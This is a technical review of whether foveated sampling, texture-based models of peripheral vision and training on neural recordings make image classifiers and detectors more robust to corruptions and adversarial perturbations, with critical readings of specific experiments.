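For $\sigma = 2.2$ and $\lambda = 5$, about 2% of the contrast remains. Even this weak setting removes nearly all the fine detail from the periphery, so stronger blur can remove little more. If a fivefold change in the blur makes little difference, the exact rate at which human acuity declines can't matter much either.

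Reddy and colleagues found that applying a uniform Gaussian blur to ordinary crops made the network only slightly harder to fool. Shrinking a single large crop helped more, but not as much as using the full cortical network, which takes crops of four sizes.

**Averaging over views** accounts for a small part of the gains. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with fixed-size perturbations, AlexNet scored 40.2% when it averaged over three crops and 47.8% with ten. When the crops were shifted slightly off the object, it scored 33.0% with one crop and 36.3% with ten. Changing the view helped more than averaging did. On ImageNet, using five random views added only 1.9 points under attack in Shah and Raj's table.

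Several fixations helped R-Blur noticeably more than a single central one, presumably because a foveated network gets little detail from an object far from its fixation point. Shah and Raj also estimate that perfect fixations would raise R-Blur's clean accuracy on ImageNet by 10 points, to about the level of the plain network. That estimate is too generous because it counts an image as correct if any of 49 fixation points gives the right label, and almost any network would improve with 49 attempts.

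**Uneven sampling.** The best evidence that unevenness itself matters comes from another control by Reddy and colleagues. They cropped the image at the same five points and enlarged each crop evenly, which magnified the views without distorting them. The network given these views was less robust than the controls with no enlargement, whereas the one given fisheye views was more robust. They suggest that uneven sampling teaches the network to use larger features, but they didn't test this.

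Foveated sampling can beat even sampling on clean images, depending on where the model fixates. With one fixation at the centre of the image, FoveaTer scored 72.8%, compared with 70.9% for a network that averages its features evenly over 5×5 blocks. With one fixation at a random point, it scored 69.8%. A central fovea benefits from photographers' tendency to put their subject in the middle. *FOVI* also reports that moderate foveation beats even sampling in image classification.

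Cheung and colleagues approached the question from the other direction and let a network learn its own sampling. The task was to find and name a handwritten digit among fragments of other digits within four glimpses. Each glimpse took 144 samples, and every sample was a weighted average of the pixels around one point. Training began with an even grid and could change the position and width of each sample. When the network could only move the whole arrangement around, as an eye does, a dense centre and a sparse surround emerged. When it could also zoom in and out between glimpses, the layout stayed much more even. The error rates were:

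| | Digits of one size | Digits of varying size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed even grid | 11.8% | 31.9% |
| Learned layout, movement only | 5.1% | 24.4% |
| Learned layout, movement and zoom | 4.0% | 24.1% |

A network that can zoom does at least as well without a pronounced fovea. Pramod and Deza attribute this to training on images at several resolutions, but the network itself zoomed at every glimpse. The fixed grid is a weak baseline because it covered only the middle of the image and training couldn't spread it out.

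None of these networks was tested on attacked or corrupted images, so the experiment can't show whether a fovea adds robustness. It does suggest that a fovea is one of several ways to combine a wide view with fine detail when samples are scarce. Reddy and colleagues' results are consistent with that. Their cortical network gets its range of scales from evenly sampled crops instead of warped sampling, yet it was about as robust as the retinal one, and combining the two mechanisms was no better than using just one.

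## Do texture-like models of peripheral vision help with clutter, occlusion and distortion?

Peripheral vision is blurrier than central vision, and people are also less able to tell how details are arranged there. Some researchers therefore scramble the outer parts of an image into texture-like patches instead of blurring them. Networks trained on such images classify scenes about as well as ordinary networks and cope slightly better with distorted images. They do no better when part of the image is missing, and slightly worse with noise. The evidence on adversarial attacks is mixed.

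### Crowding

A letter in the corner of one's eye may be easy to name when it stands alone but hard to name, at the same size, when other letters are close on both sides. Psychologists call this effect crowding. *Crowding Changes Appearance* (Greenwood, Bex and Dakin, 2010) describes it as the fundamental limit on peripheral vision and shows that it also changes how things look. When observers viewed a patch of random visual noise surrounded by striped patches, the noise seemed to have stripes with the same orientation as its neighbours. Observers missed the change when real stripes with that orientation replaced the noise, but they easily noticed stripes with a different orientation.

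Bouma's law is a rule of thumb that neighbours interfere with a target when they are closer to it than about half its eccentricity. An object 10 degrees from the centre of gaze would need about 5 degrees of clear space around it. *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision* (Strasburger, 2020) argues that the rule is not quite right in this simple form. Blurring an image can't reproduce this interference because, as *COCO-Periph* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2024) points out, most of the information loss in peripheral vision happens in the visual cortex, after the retina has sampled the image.

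### Texture statistics in place of positions

The leading explanation is that the brain summarizes the periphery instead of recording it in detail. Two closely related models make this precise, one by Freeman and Simoncelli (2011) and one by Rosenholtz and colleagues, called the texture tiling model. Both cover the visual field with overlapping pooling regions whose width grows with eccentricity $r$:

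$$d = s\,r$$

The scaling factor $s$ determines how wide each region is. With $s = 0.5$, a region 10 degrees from the centre of gaze is about 5 degrees wide, which matches Bouma's law.

Within each region, the models keep a set of statistics that Portilla and Simoncelli had devised to describe textures such as gravel or cloth. Rosenholtz (2020), in *Demystifying visual awareness*, explains the computation in two stages. The first stage resembles V1 and produces maps of how strongly filters of various orientations and sizes respond at each point. The second stage multiplies pairs of maps point by point and averages the products over the region:

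$$S_{ab} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,b_i$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two maps' values at position $i$. The pairs can differ in orientation or scale, or one map can be shifted slightly against the other. The full set also includes statistics of brightness.

Suppose a region has four positions, with horizontal edges at the first and third and vertical edges at the first and fourth. Then $a = (1,0,1,0)$, $b = (1,0,0,1)$ and their average product is $S_{ab} = 1/4$. The two edges coincide somewhere, so the region probably contains a corner. Shuffling the four positions doesn't change the average, so we can't tell from it where the corner is. Similarly, when two letters share a region, the statistics preserve their strokes and corners but not which stroke belongs to which letter. Blur has roughly the opposite effect, since it erases strokes and corners but leaves large shapes in place.

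### Metamers, and how to make them quickly

Two different images are metamers for a model if the model gives both the same statistics. To make one, a program starts from random noise $x_0$ and adjusts its pixels by gradient descent until its statistics match those of the original image $x$:

$$x' = \arg\min_{x_0} \lVert S(x) - S(x_0) \rVert$$

If people who fixate the right point can't tell such images apart, the model keeps all the information that their vision keeps. Experimenters can then raise $s$ until people notice a difference.

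*Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems* (Deza and Konkle, 2020) lists the critical values that several groups found this way. Freeman and Simoncelli's was 0.46, but they compared synthesized images only with one another and used only four scenes. Comparing a synthesized image with an original is a stricter test, because two synthesized images can look odd in the same way. Studies that did this found critical values of 0.24 and of roughly 0.2 to 0.35. People therefore retain more about the layout of a real scene than a model with $s = 0.5$ does. Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers* that no single scaling rule suits all images.

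The account has other problems. Adding shapes around a crowded target can make it easier to identify, an effect called uncrowding. *Beyond Bouma's window* (Doerig, Bornet and colleagues, 2019) found that some models of crowding have difficulty explaining this effect. It is also unclear where in the brain crowding arises. Freeman and Simoncelli linked their statistics to V2, but *Human V4 size predicts crowding distance* reports that a person's crowding distance is related to the size of their V4, not their V1, V2 or V3. If the theory turned out to be wrong about people, texture pooling could still help a network, but the biological argument for it would be weaker.

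Training networks on these images was impractical at first because synthesis is slow. At six hours per image, 100,000 images would take one processor core about 68 years. Later versions use neural networks to speed this up. Fridman, Reimer and colleagues (2017), in *SideEye*, trained a network to imitate the output of the slow method, which reduced the time to milliseconds. Deza and two colleagues used style transfer, the technique that redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting. An encoder network turns the image into a code, and the program mixes the code for each pooling region $i$ with that of noise with a similar texture:

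$$z'_i = (1-\alpha_i)\,z_i + \alpha_i\,t_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the region's own code, $t_i$ is the texture code, and $\alpha_i$ sets the amount of scrambling. A decoder network then turns the result back into an image. This takes about a second per image, or 28 hours for 100,000 images.

### Scenes with a scrambled periphery

Deza and Konkle used the style-transfer method to train networks on 90,000 pictures of 20 kinds of scene, such as kitchens, bridges and waterfalls. They compared four kinds of input:

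- The texture input has a sharp centre and a scrambled periphery. They set $s$ to 0.4, more than people would fail to notice, to make any effect easier to detect.
- The foveated-blur input has the same sharp centre but a blurred periphery.
- The uniform-blur input is equally blurred everywhere.
- The reference input passes through the same encoder and decoder without any scrambling.

For each input they trained ten AlexNets and ten ResNet18s, 80 networks in all. They adjusted the two blurs to do as much damage as the scrambling, as measured by structural similarity, a standard measure of image quality. Whether the match is fair depends on the measure:

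| Input | Structural similarity to reference | Mean squared pixel error | Texture-tolerant distance (DISTS) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texture | 0.58 | 977 | 0.20 |
| Foveated blur | 0.58 | 507 | 0.35 |
| Uniform blur | 0.57 | 459 | 0.36 |

The scrambling changes pixel values about twice as much as the blurs do, but it preserves texture much better. Deza and Konkle emphasize the pixel error, which puts the texture networks at a disadvantage. But if texture identifies a scene, the texture networks had the better input.

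When tested on the kind of image they had trained on, the texture networks were more accurate than both kinds of blur network and about as accurate as the reference networks. Scrambling most of the picture therefore barely reduced accuracy on this task. A kitchen or waterfall can still be recognized from its materials and patterns when they are in the wrong places.

Deza and Konkle tested occlusion by covering increasingly large parts of the image from the left, from the top, in the centre or around the edge. In every case, the texture networks did better than the blur networks and about as well as the reference networks, which have no biological stage. The paper's claim of greater robustness to occlusion is therefore true only in comparison with blur.

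Deza and Konkle also covered the images after scrambling or blurring them. In real vision, the covering object would enter the pooling regions too, and its edges would mix with those of nearby objects. The experiment therefore tests how well a classifier copes with missing patches, but not whether texture pooling helps when one object blocks another.

In the distortion tests, the texture and reference networks did much better than the blur networks when only fine detail was left in the images, but the blur networks did better when fine detail was removed. This makes sense because scrambling moves fine detail around without removing it, so the texture networks can still rely on it. Deza and Konkle call the reference networks an upper bound because their images contain the most information. That would hold for a perfect classifier, but it doesn't hold for these trained networks, since the blur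 networks did better on images without fine detail.

Both kinds of foveated network, those with a texture-like periphery and those with a blurred one, learned to rely more on the centre of the image. Deza and Konkle tested this with hybrid images that showed one scene in the middle and a different one around it. They had expected training on a distorted periphery to make the networks rely more on the periphery.

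### Attacks on scene and object classifiers

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of a Foveated Texture Transform Module* (2021), Gant, Banburski and Deza put the style-transfer stage into VGG-11, a small convolutional network, and attacked it with PGD. They trained ten networks on 20 kinds of scene and ten on 20 kinds of object. The texture stage significantly improved robust accuracy for scenes, most clearly at the point in training with the lowest error on held-out images. The improvement for objects was not statistically significant. They found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

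One explanation is that texture alone often identifies a scene, while recognizing an object depends more on how its parts fit together. Pooling would then push a scene classifier toward features that are useful and hard to disturb, but remove information about the arrangement of parts that an object classifier needs. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other don't by themselves show that the two effects differ. The two datasets also differ in ways other than the importance of texture. Since the style-transfer stage is random, PGD could also overestimate robustness unless it averages gradients over many draws.

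### Adversarially trained networks and the human periphery

Adversarially trained networks may have something in common with peripheral vision, even though adversarial training involves no biology. *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (Harrington and Deza, 2022) tested this by making metamers for two ResNet-50s, one adversarially trained and one ordinary. It used the method described above, but matched activity in the network's second-to-last layer instead of texture statistics, so that each synthesized image produces nearly the same activity in that layer as the original photograph.

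The ordinary network's metamers bear no resemblance to the original image, while the adversarially trained network's metamers keep its overall layout but have local, texture-like distortions. Harrington and Deza compared them with "texforms", which are made using Freeman and Simoncelli's model with pooling regions that stay the same wherever the picture appears.

Twelve students viewed each image for a tenth of a second, at various distances from the centre of gaze. In one task, they saw three images in succession in the periphery and picked the odd one out, so guessing would be correct 33% of the time. In the other, they looked directly at one image and then chose which of two peripheral images matched it, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Some trials compared an original with a synthesized image, and others compared two synthesized images that had started from different noise.

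The students almost always distinguished the ordinary network's metamers from the originals, at every eccentricity. With the adversarially trained network's metamers, their accuracy fell as the images appeared farther from the center of gaze, and reached chance slightly beyond 30 degrees. Their accuracy with texforms fell in much the same way. The adversarially trained network classified texforms correctly nearly twice as often as the ordinary one.

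The experiment shows that an adversarially trained network ignores some of the same changes that people miss in the far periphery, and that an ordinary network ignores very different ones. It is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, for several reasons:

- Harrington and Deza had tuned the texforms in advance so that their average distortion matched that of the adversarially trained network's images. This makes similar curves more likely.
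- They didn't test other distortions of equal strength, such as blur or warping. Many mild distortions become harder to see farther from the centre of gaze, so a similar decline needn't come from texture pooling.
- The pictures were only 6.7 degrees wide. At 30 degrees, a pooling region with $s = 0.5$ is about 15 degrees wide and could contain the whole picture. The texture account then predicts that any image with roughly the right texture will pass for the original. That is compatible with the result but doesn't single out adversarially trained networks.

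The experiment also can't show that texture pooling causes robustness, which Harrington and Deza offer only as a conjecture. They suggest that because a person's moving eyes see the same object both sharply and in many peripheral versions, learning to treat these as one object might make recognition more stable. They cite a 2019 finding by Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary training on images synthesized from a robust network produces a fairly robust network. If peripheral images resemble those images, training on them might also make a network robust. Harrington and Deza did not train a network on texforms because making enough of them could have taken months. The closest direct test, by Gant and colleagues, found a significant benefit only for scenes.

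### Object detection with COCO-Periph

An object detector has to draw a box around every object in a picture, so it needs the information about position that pooling discards. To study this, Harrington and colleagues built COCO-Periph by applying the texture tiling model to COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. This took over six months of computing. To avoid choosing a fixation point for each picture, they used pooling regions of one size across each picture, as if the whole scene lay 5, 10, 15 or 20 degrees from the centre of gaze.

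The usual score for detectors is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both correct labels and tightly fitting boxes. The table shows results for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, with and without training on COCO-Periph, and for a newer and stronger detector without it:

| Detector | Original images | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 36.7 | 29.4 | 19.9 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
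| Fine-tuned on COCO-Periph | 36.1 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 13.9 | 10.8 |
| Trained on COCO-Periph from the start | 33.8 | 30.5 | 28.1 | 15.8 | 12.7 |
| DINO with a FocalNet back end | 58.4 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 20.2 | 15.0 |

Peripheral training roughly triples Faster R-CNN's score at 20 degrees. Even so, the newer detector does better at every distance with no such training.

All the scores collapse beyond 10 degrees, partly because the image no longer contains each object's original position, so no training can fully recover it. The texture tiling model can move an object by about the width of a pooling region. A detector that draws a perfect box around the object's new position then scores badly because the label still gives the old one.

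Harrington and colleagues therefore compared people and detectors on an easier task. Ten people viewed pairs of original photographs that were identical except that an editing program had removed an object from one of them. They fixated 5 to 20 degrees away from the object's location and said which photograph contained it. The detectors received texture versions of the same photographs. A detector was correct if it responded more strongly to the photograph with the object, under any label, within a box around the object's location that was enlarged by half the width of a pooling region. The critical eccentricity is the distance from fixation at which accuracy falls to 75%, halfway between chance and perfect accuracy.

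People's critical eccentricity was more than 5 degrees greater than any off-the-shelf detector's. In a control experiment, five people looked directly at the texture versions and did about as well as people who viewed the originals peripherally. So the texture images contain enough information to tell whether an object is present, but the detectors don't use it.

Training on COCO-Periph from the start raised Faster R-CNN's critical eccentricity by nearly 5 degrees, the best result of any detector tested, though people still did better. But the detector trained this way was worse at naming objects. When Harrington and colleagues gave it the right box, it favoured the right label less strongly than the ordinary version did. They suggest that this fits the role of peripheral vision, which is partly to guide the next eye movement. A person who notices something at the edge of vision can look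 straight at it to identify it, but these detectors had no sharp central vision to redirect. The naming result comes from one detector's labelling stage on 24 scenes, so it is weak evidence about whether peripheral training would help an ordinary image classifier.

Peripheral training also didn't give the detectors a human-like response to clutter. People could detect objects farther from the centre of gaze when the objects were large or the scene contained few others. The detectors' critical eccentricity stayed low for large objects and showed no strong relationship with the number of objects, even after training on images in which texture pooling had jumbled neighbouring things together. The detectors also did poorly in sparse scenes, so the lack of a strong relationship with the number of objects doesn't show that they handle clutter well.

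Harrington and colleagues then tested the detectors on ordinary, unpooled photographs with the 15 common corruptions. The scores are again average precision:

| Detector | Clean | All corruptions | Elastic distortion | Brightness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 36.7 | 17.3 | 11.9 | 28.3 |
| Fine-tuned on COCO-Periph | 36.1 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 27.3 |
| Trained on COCO-Periph from the start | 33.8 | 16.7 | 15.0 | 25.3 |

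They write that training from the start slightly raised the average score over all corruptions, but their figures show that it fell by 0.6 points. Only fine-tuning raised the average, by 0.1 points. The version trained from the start keeps a slightly larger share of its clean score (49% against 47%), but that is because its clean score is lower.

Peripheral training helped most with geometric corruptions that shift small parts of the image, such as elastic distortion and glass blur. It slightly hurt performance on noise and contrast changes. Texture pooling also rearranges small parts of the image, so training on it works much like training on warped images. It leaves fine detail in the image, as Deza and Konkle's tests also suggest, so it does little to reduce a network's reliance on the detail that noise corrupts.

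## Does training a network to match neural recordings make it more robust?

Neural-data regularization trains a network to match recordings of brain activity. In most published experiments, this makes the network somewhat more robust to noise, corruptions or small adversarial perturbations. It is less clear that the improvement comes from information about the brain in the recordings. When researchers scramble the recordings so that each response is paired with the wrong image, the benefit disappears in some experiments and remains almost unchanged in others.

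### Three ways to measure the mismatch

These methods all add a weighted neural term, $\lambda\, L_{\text{neural}}$, to the usual training objective, but they compute $L_{\text{neural}}$ differently. A layer may have thousands of units while the recording covers a few dozen neurons, and nobody knows which unit should correspond to which neuron, so $L_{\text{neural}}$ can't simply be the difference between their responses.

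One solution is to compare images instead of neurons. If $r_i$ is the list of all the neurons' responses to image $i$, the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ in the brain is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{r_i \cdot r_j}{\|r_i\|\,\|r_j\|}$$

The same formula gives a similarity $\hat S_{ij}$ for the activity of a network layer, and the mismatch is

$$L_{\text{neural}} = \sum_{i,j}\big(S_{ij} - \hat S_{ij}\big)^2$$

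The penalty is large when a layer responds similarly to two images that the animal's neurons distinguish clearly. In *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019) used this penalty with recordings from macaque V1. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) used a more elaborate version with mouse V1. They subtracted the average response from each list, gave unreliable neurons less weight, and selected which of five layers to match through training. The result was usually a single early layer.

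Another solution is to have the network predict the responses. The image passes through a shared trunk of layers, after which one branch names the object and a second branch $h$ predicts the neural data:

$$L_{\text{neural}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| h(z(x_i)) - r_i \big\|^2$$

Here $z(x_i)$ is the trunk's output for image $x_i$. Errors in either branch change the trunk, so classification has to use features that also help predict neural responses. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, used recordings from macaque V1. Two other groups used noninvasive recordings from people. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small blocks of tissue. Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024), in *Limited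 but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp.

The third kind of mismatch is based on correlation. Canonical correlation analysis looks for a weighted sum of the network's units and a weighted sum of the neurons that rise and fall together across images. With $x$ for the units' activity and $y$ for the neurons', it chooses weights $a$ and $b$ to maximize

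$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(a^{\top}x,\; b^{\top}y\big)$$

and then looks for further pairs of sums that capture something new. The "deep" version first passes $x$ and $y$ through two small networks, so it can also find nonlinear relationships. Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, used ten such pairs and rewarded the network for a high average correlation.

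These groups disagree about how strict the match should be. Li and colleagues prefer matching similarities over predicting neural responses directly, because a prediction branch can undo many distortions of the trunk's representation. For example, the branch could still predict the neurons perfectly if the trunk stretched some directions and shrank others. Pirlot and colleagues think matching similarities is too strict because it forces an entire layer, including units that represent something else, to resemble the few neurons that happened to be near the electrodes. Those neurons respond to only part of the visual field.

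The experiments also differ in almost everything else:

| Study | Recordings | Images shown | Networks and training data | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | Mouse V1, about 8,000 neurons at a time | 5,100 grey photographs | ResNet18 and ResNet34, grey CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise; PGD and several other attacks |
| Federer and colleagues | V1 of 3 anaesthetized macaques, 392 neurons | 270 photographs | CORnet-Z and VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy; wrong labels in training |
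| Safarani and colleagues | V1 of 2 awake macaques, 458 neurons | 24,075 grey photographs | VGG-19, grey Tiny ImageNet | 14 common corruptions |
| Pirlot and colleagues | The same macaque recordings as Federer and colleagues | 956 photographs and striped patterns | CORnet-Z and ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy; a one-step attack |
| Shao and colleagues (2024) | Human fMRI, seven visual areas, mainly one person | 9,841 photographs | ResNet18, 50 ImageNet categories | PGD, AutoAttack and three other attacks |
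| Guo and colleagues | Human EEG, 17 electrodes, 10 people | 16,540 photographs | ResNet50, 1,654 object categories | PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories. CORnet-Z is a small network with one convolutional layer for each of V1, V2, V4 and IT. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Of the six studies, only Li and colleagues tested both distorted and attacked images, and their only distortion was Gaussian noise. None tested the same networks on both adversarial attacks and the full range of common corruptions.

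### Replacing recordings with a model of them

Neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same image, and this noise distorts the similarities between images. The noise in the responses to two different images is unrelated, so on average it adds nothing to the product $r_i \cdot r_j$. But it does make both lists longer, and the formula divides by their lengths. Once the average response has been subtracted, the measured similarity is roughly

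$$S^{\text{measured}}_{ij} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \eta^2}\; S^{\text{true}}_{ij}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the part of the variance that depends on the image and $\eta^2$ is the noise. If the two are equal, every similarity shrinks by half, and random errors come on top of that.

Averaging over repeated showings reduces the noise but takes up recording time. In each session, Li and colleagues showed 100 images ten times and 5,000 images once, for a total of 6,000 showings. Showing every image ten times would have taken 51,000. For the 100 repeated images, similarities computed from single showings correlated at only 0.39 with those computed from the averages.

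They therefore trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's response. Its inputs were the image, the position and size of the mouse's pupil, and the mouse's running speed, since eye and body movements also affect activity in V1. The predictions contain no random noise, and similarities computed from them had a correlation of 0.73 with the averages. Li and colleagues used the predictions for the 5,000 images shown once, averaged over eight sessions, as the target for their classifier. The classifier was much less robust to noise when its target was computed from the raw recordings.

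A fitted model can also predict responses to images the animal never saw. Safarani and colleagues recorded responses to about 24,000 images and used their model to generate responses to all 100,000 training images in Tiny ImageNet, so the classifier could learn both tasks from the same pictures. They measured robustness by dividing the network's accuracy on each corruption by the accuracy of a network trained on labels alone, and averaging these ratios. Training on raw responses gave a score of 109%, and training on predicted responses gave 118%. They attribute the difference to the larger, better-matched set of images and the removal of noise, but they didn't test these factors separately.

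Safarani and colleagues got half of the full benefit from raw recordings, while Li and colleagues got much less. The choice of loss may explain part of this difference. Noise that averages to zero doesn't change the best prediction of a neuron's response, so a network trained to predict responses directly can still learn from noisy recordings if there are enough images. But the noise pulls all the similarities toward zero, and more images don't correct that.

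When the target is a fitted model, the classifier learns from another artificial network, so some of the benefit could come from that network's design or training rather than from the animal's neural responses. The 109% score for raw responses is useful evidence here because no fitted model was involved.

### What happens when the responses are shuffled

Besides making a network more brain-like, a neural loss gives it a second task and limits how closely it can fit its training labels. Many machine-learning methods impose such limits without using any biology, and they often improve performance on new images. The standard control is to pair the recordings with the wrong images. This preserves the neurons' activity levels and variability but no longer matches each recording to the image the animal saw.

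The results with exact figures are:

| Study and measure | Labels only | Shuffled data | Real data | Share of the gain left after shuffling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safarani and colleagues, corruption score | 100% | 98% | 118% | none |
| Li and colleagues, smallest successful perturbation, ∞-norm | 0.0025 | 0.0030 | 0.0034 | about half |
| Li and colleagues, the same, 2-norm | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 | about half |
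| Pirlot and colleagues, clean accuracy | 47.4% | about 51.9% | 52.3% | about nine-tenths |
| Federer and colleagues, errors within the right group of categories | 22.8% | 23.9% | 23.9% | all |

If shuffling the neural responses removes the benefit, the network must have learned something from how the neurons respond to particular images. Safarani and colleagues give the clearest evidence of this for corruptions. Their network improved on 9 of the 14 corruption types, mostly noise, blur and digital distortions, while the network trained on shuffled responses didn't improve on any. The network trained on real responses didn't improve on weather corruptions, where the VOneBlock also did poorly on ImageNet. Safarani and colleagues trained 60 networks with 12 balances between the two tasks and found that those that predicted V1 better were also more robust. After controlling for clean accuracy,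 this relationship was about 200 times steeper with real data than with shuffled data.

The 18% gain is an average of relative changes, so a change counts for more when the starting accuracy is low. An improvement from 5% to 10% on a hard corruption counts as +100%, while a drop from 40% to 35% on an easy one counts as only −12.5%, although the two cancel out in percentage points. Clean accuracy fell from 49.3% to 46.3% with real neural responses and to 44.7% with shuffled ones, so a mismatched target can itself do some harm. Comparing real data only with shuffled data would therefore exaggerate the benefit of the real data, so a network trained on labels alone is also needed for comparison.

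Shao and colleagues (2024) make the clearest case that this training helps against adversarial attacks. They compared networks trained on predicted fMRI responses with four controls: a network trained on labels alone, one trained to match an untrained prediction model, and two trained on the predicted responses to a different, randomly chosen image. All four controls were about equally easy to fool, and all seven networks trained on correctly matched responses were harder to fool. The networks ranked in much the same order under AutoAttack and the other attacks, and also when the researchers froze them and trained new layers to write captions. One weakness is that the researchers divided each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy, so the score doesn't penalize a network for becoming worse at ordinary images.

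If part of the benefit remains after the neural target is shuffled, generic regularization and image-specific information probably both contribute. Li and colleagues found that part of it did remain, for both noise and attacks. At their highest noise level, a network trained on labels alone was about 20% accurate, one trained with the neural target was about 50% accurate, and one trained with the shuffled target was in between. Training with the neural target lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly.

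The gain of 30 points on noisy images is large, but the adversarial gain is very small. A perturbation of 0.0034 is less than one brightness step out of 255. Li and colleagues report 0.029 for adversarial training, more than eight times as much. But their neural-data method used no attacks in training, and it improved robustness under several norms.

The EEG experiment also partly succeeded. Guo and colleagues started from a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet and tried 24 designs for the branch that predicts EEG, each with data from ten people and three random seeds. The most robust design used the last two blocks of the network as input to that branch. Averaged over attack strengths, its accuracy exceeded the ordinary network's by 8.0 percentage points under 2-norm PGD, 4.4 under ∞-norm PGD and 7.6 under the Carlini–Wagner attack. A design that used only the last block gained between one and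 two points. Training with shuffled EEG or random numbers also helped, but real EEG helped most. The paper's title calls the gains limited but consistent, which seems right. These networks resist only extremely small perturbations, since most of the ∞-norm budgets were at or below 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step.

Federer and colleagues found that training with real V1 data modestly raised accuracy on clean images. Shuffled data did nearly as well, which suggests that the recordings mostly acted as a regularizer. The networks trained with V1 data also made slightly more sensible mistakes. CIFAR-100 sorts its categories into 20 groups, such as small mammals, and 23.9% of these networks' errors stayed within the right group, against 22.8% without neural data. Shuffled data also gave 23.9%. Training with V1 data also helped when the researchers deliberately mislabelled between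 10% and 50% of the training images. At the 10% level, random targets with V1-like statistics helped too.

Pirlot and colleagues got a larger improvement from the same recordings using deep canonical correlation, which raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 4.9 points. Most of this gain again remained with shuffled data, which came within 0.4 points of the real recordings. Random numbers unrelated to any neuron did similarly well. Without a neural loss, accuracy levelled off after about 40 passes through the training data, but with one it kept improving by about five points, as one would expect if the loss were reducing overfitting. ResNet-50, a stronger network, improved only from 68.1% to 68.6%.

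In the same experiment, the network trained on real responses did better under moderate attacks than the one trained on shuffled responses, even though their clean accuracies were nearly equal. Pirlot and colleagues conclude that the brain's detailed representation of images provides some protection. The evidence is weak because their only attack was the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the gradient. In another comparison, networks trained with random numbers overtook the one trained with real data as the attack became stronger.

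### Why the controls disagree

The way each loss responds to scrambled data may explain much of the disagreement. Take direct prediction first. If each image comes with the response to some other image chosen at random, the image gives no clue to the target. The best the network can do is predict every neuron's average response:

$$h(z(x)) = \mathbb{E}[r]$$

The prediction branch can produce these constants whatever the trunk computes. Training on shuffled responses therefore has almost no effect on the trunk and should bring no benefit, and both Safarani and colleagues and Shao and colleagues (2024) found none.

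Pairwise similarity has no such branch between the layer and the target. If the similarities carry no information about the images, the best fit is to give every pair of images the same similarity, and only the layer itself can do that. The value it has to reach depends on the statistics of the recordings. For random responses with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the similarity between two images is about

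$$S \approx \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Federer and colleagues tried two sets of random responses. One had the mean and standard deviation of the V1 data (0.495 and 0.582), which gives a similarity of about 0.42 between responses to different images. The other had the same standard deviation but a mean of 5, which gives about 0.99. The first target trains the layer to keep images well apart, while the second trains it to respond to all of them almost identically. As expected, the V1-like numbers worked better. Federer and colleagues rightly conclude that the statistics of the neural data matter, but the relevant statistic here may be little more than how far apart the images should be. This explanation also fits their finding that real V1 data made the activity of the network's units more varied.

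The EEG result doesn't fit this explanation as well, because Guo and colleagues used direct prediction and shuffled data still helped. If the wrong pairings stayed the same throughout training, the network could have memorized some of them over 200 passes, which would have influenced the trunk's weights. Their training also adjusted the weights of the two losses automatically, which could have changed how the network learned to classify. Neither possibility has been tested.

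### Is the brain a better teacher than another network?

A shuffled control tests whether the target has to contain information about the images, but it can't rule out that any good visual representation would work, even one that didn't come from a brain.

Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the mouse data with similarities from a layer of VGG19, a network pretrained on ImageNet. They chose a layer that earlier work had found to resemble V1. This target was less effective than the mouse data. It helped less against noise, and under attack it raised the smallest successful ∞-norm perturbation from 0.0025 to 0.0028, less than the shuffled data did.

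A robust network makes a better teacher than an ordinary one. Safarani and colleagues trained a network, the Oracle, on the 14 corruptions themselves. They attached a branch to its early layers that predicted V1 responses, and used the branch's output on clean images as a training target for a new network. The new network never saw a corrupted image, but it became almost as robust as the Oracle in most cases. Its accuracy on clean images was 49.6%, slightly higher than that of the network trained on labels alone. This shows that training on a robust network's responses to clean images can transfer robustness to corrupted ones, which the approach depends on. It also means that successful transfer is not evidence of anything uniquely biological. Training on the corruptions directly is simpler when they are known in advance, but Safarani and colleagues argue that nobody can anticipate every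 corruption, and that the visual system already copes with most of them.

Ordinary regularization is another alternative. Shao and colleagues (2024) trained five networks with different amounts of weight decay, which penalizes large weights, chosen so that the networks' outputs changed about as smoothly with the input as those of the fMRI-trained networks. At equal smoothness, the fMRI-trained networks better resisted perturbations computed on an ordinary network and relied more on shape. But perturbations transfer best between similar networks, and the fMRI-trained networks had moved further from the ordinary one than the weight-decay networks had. Their greater resistance could partly reflect that difference rather than greater robustness in general.

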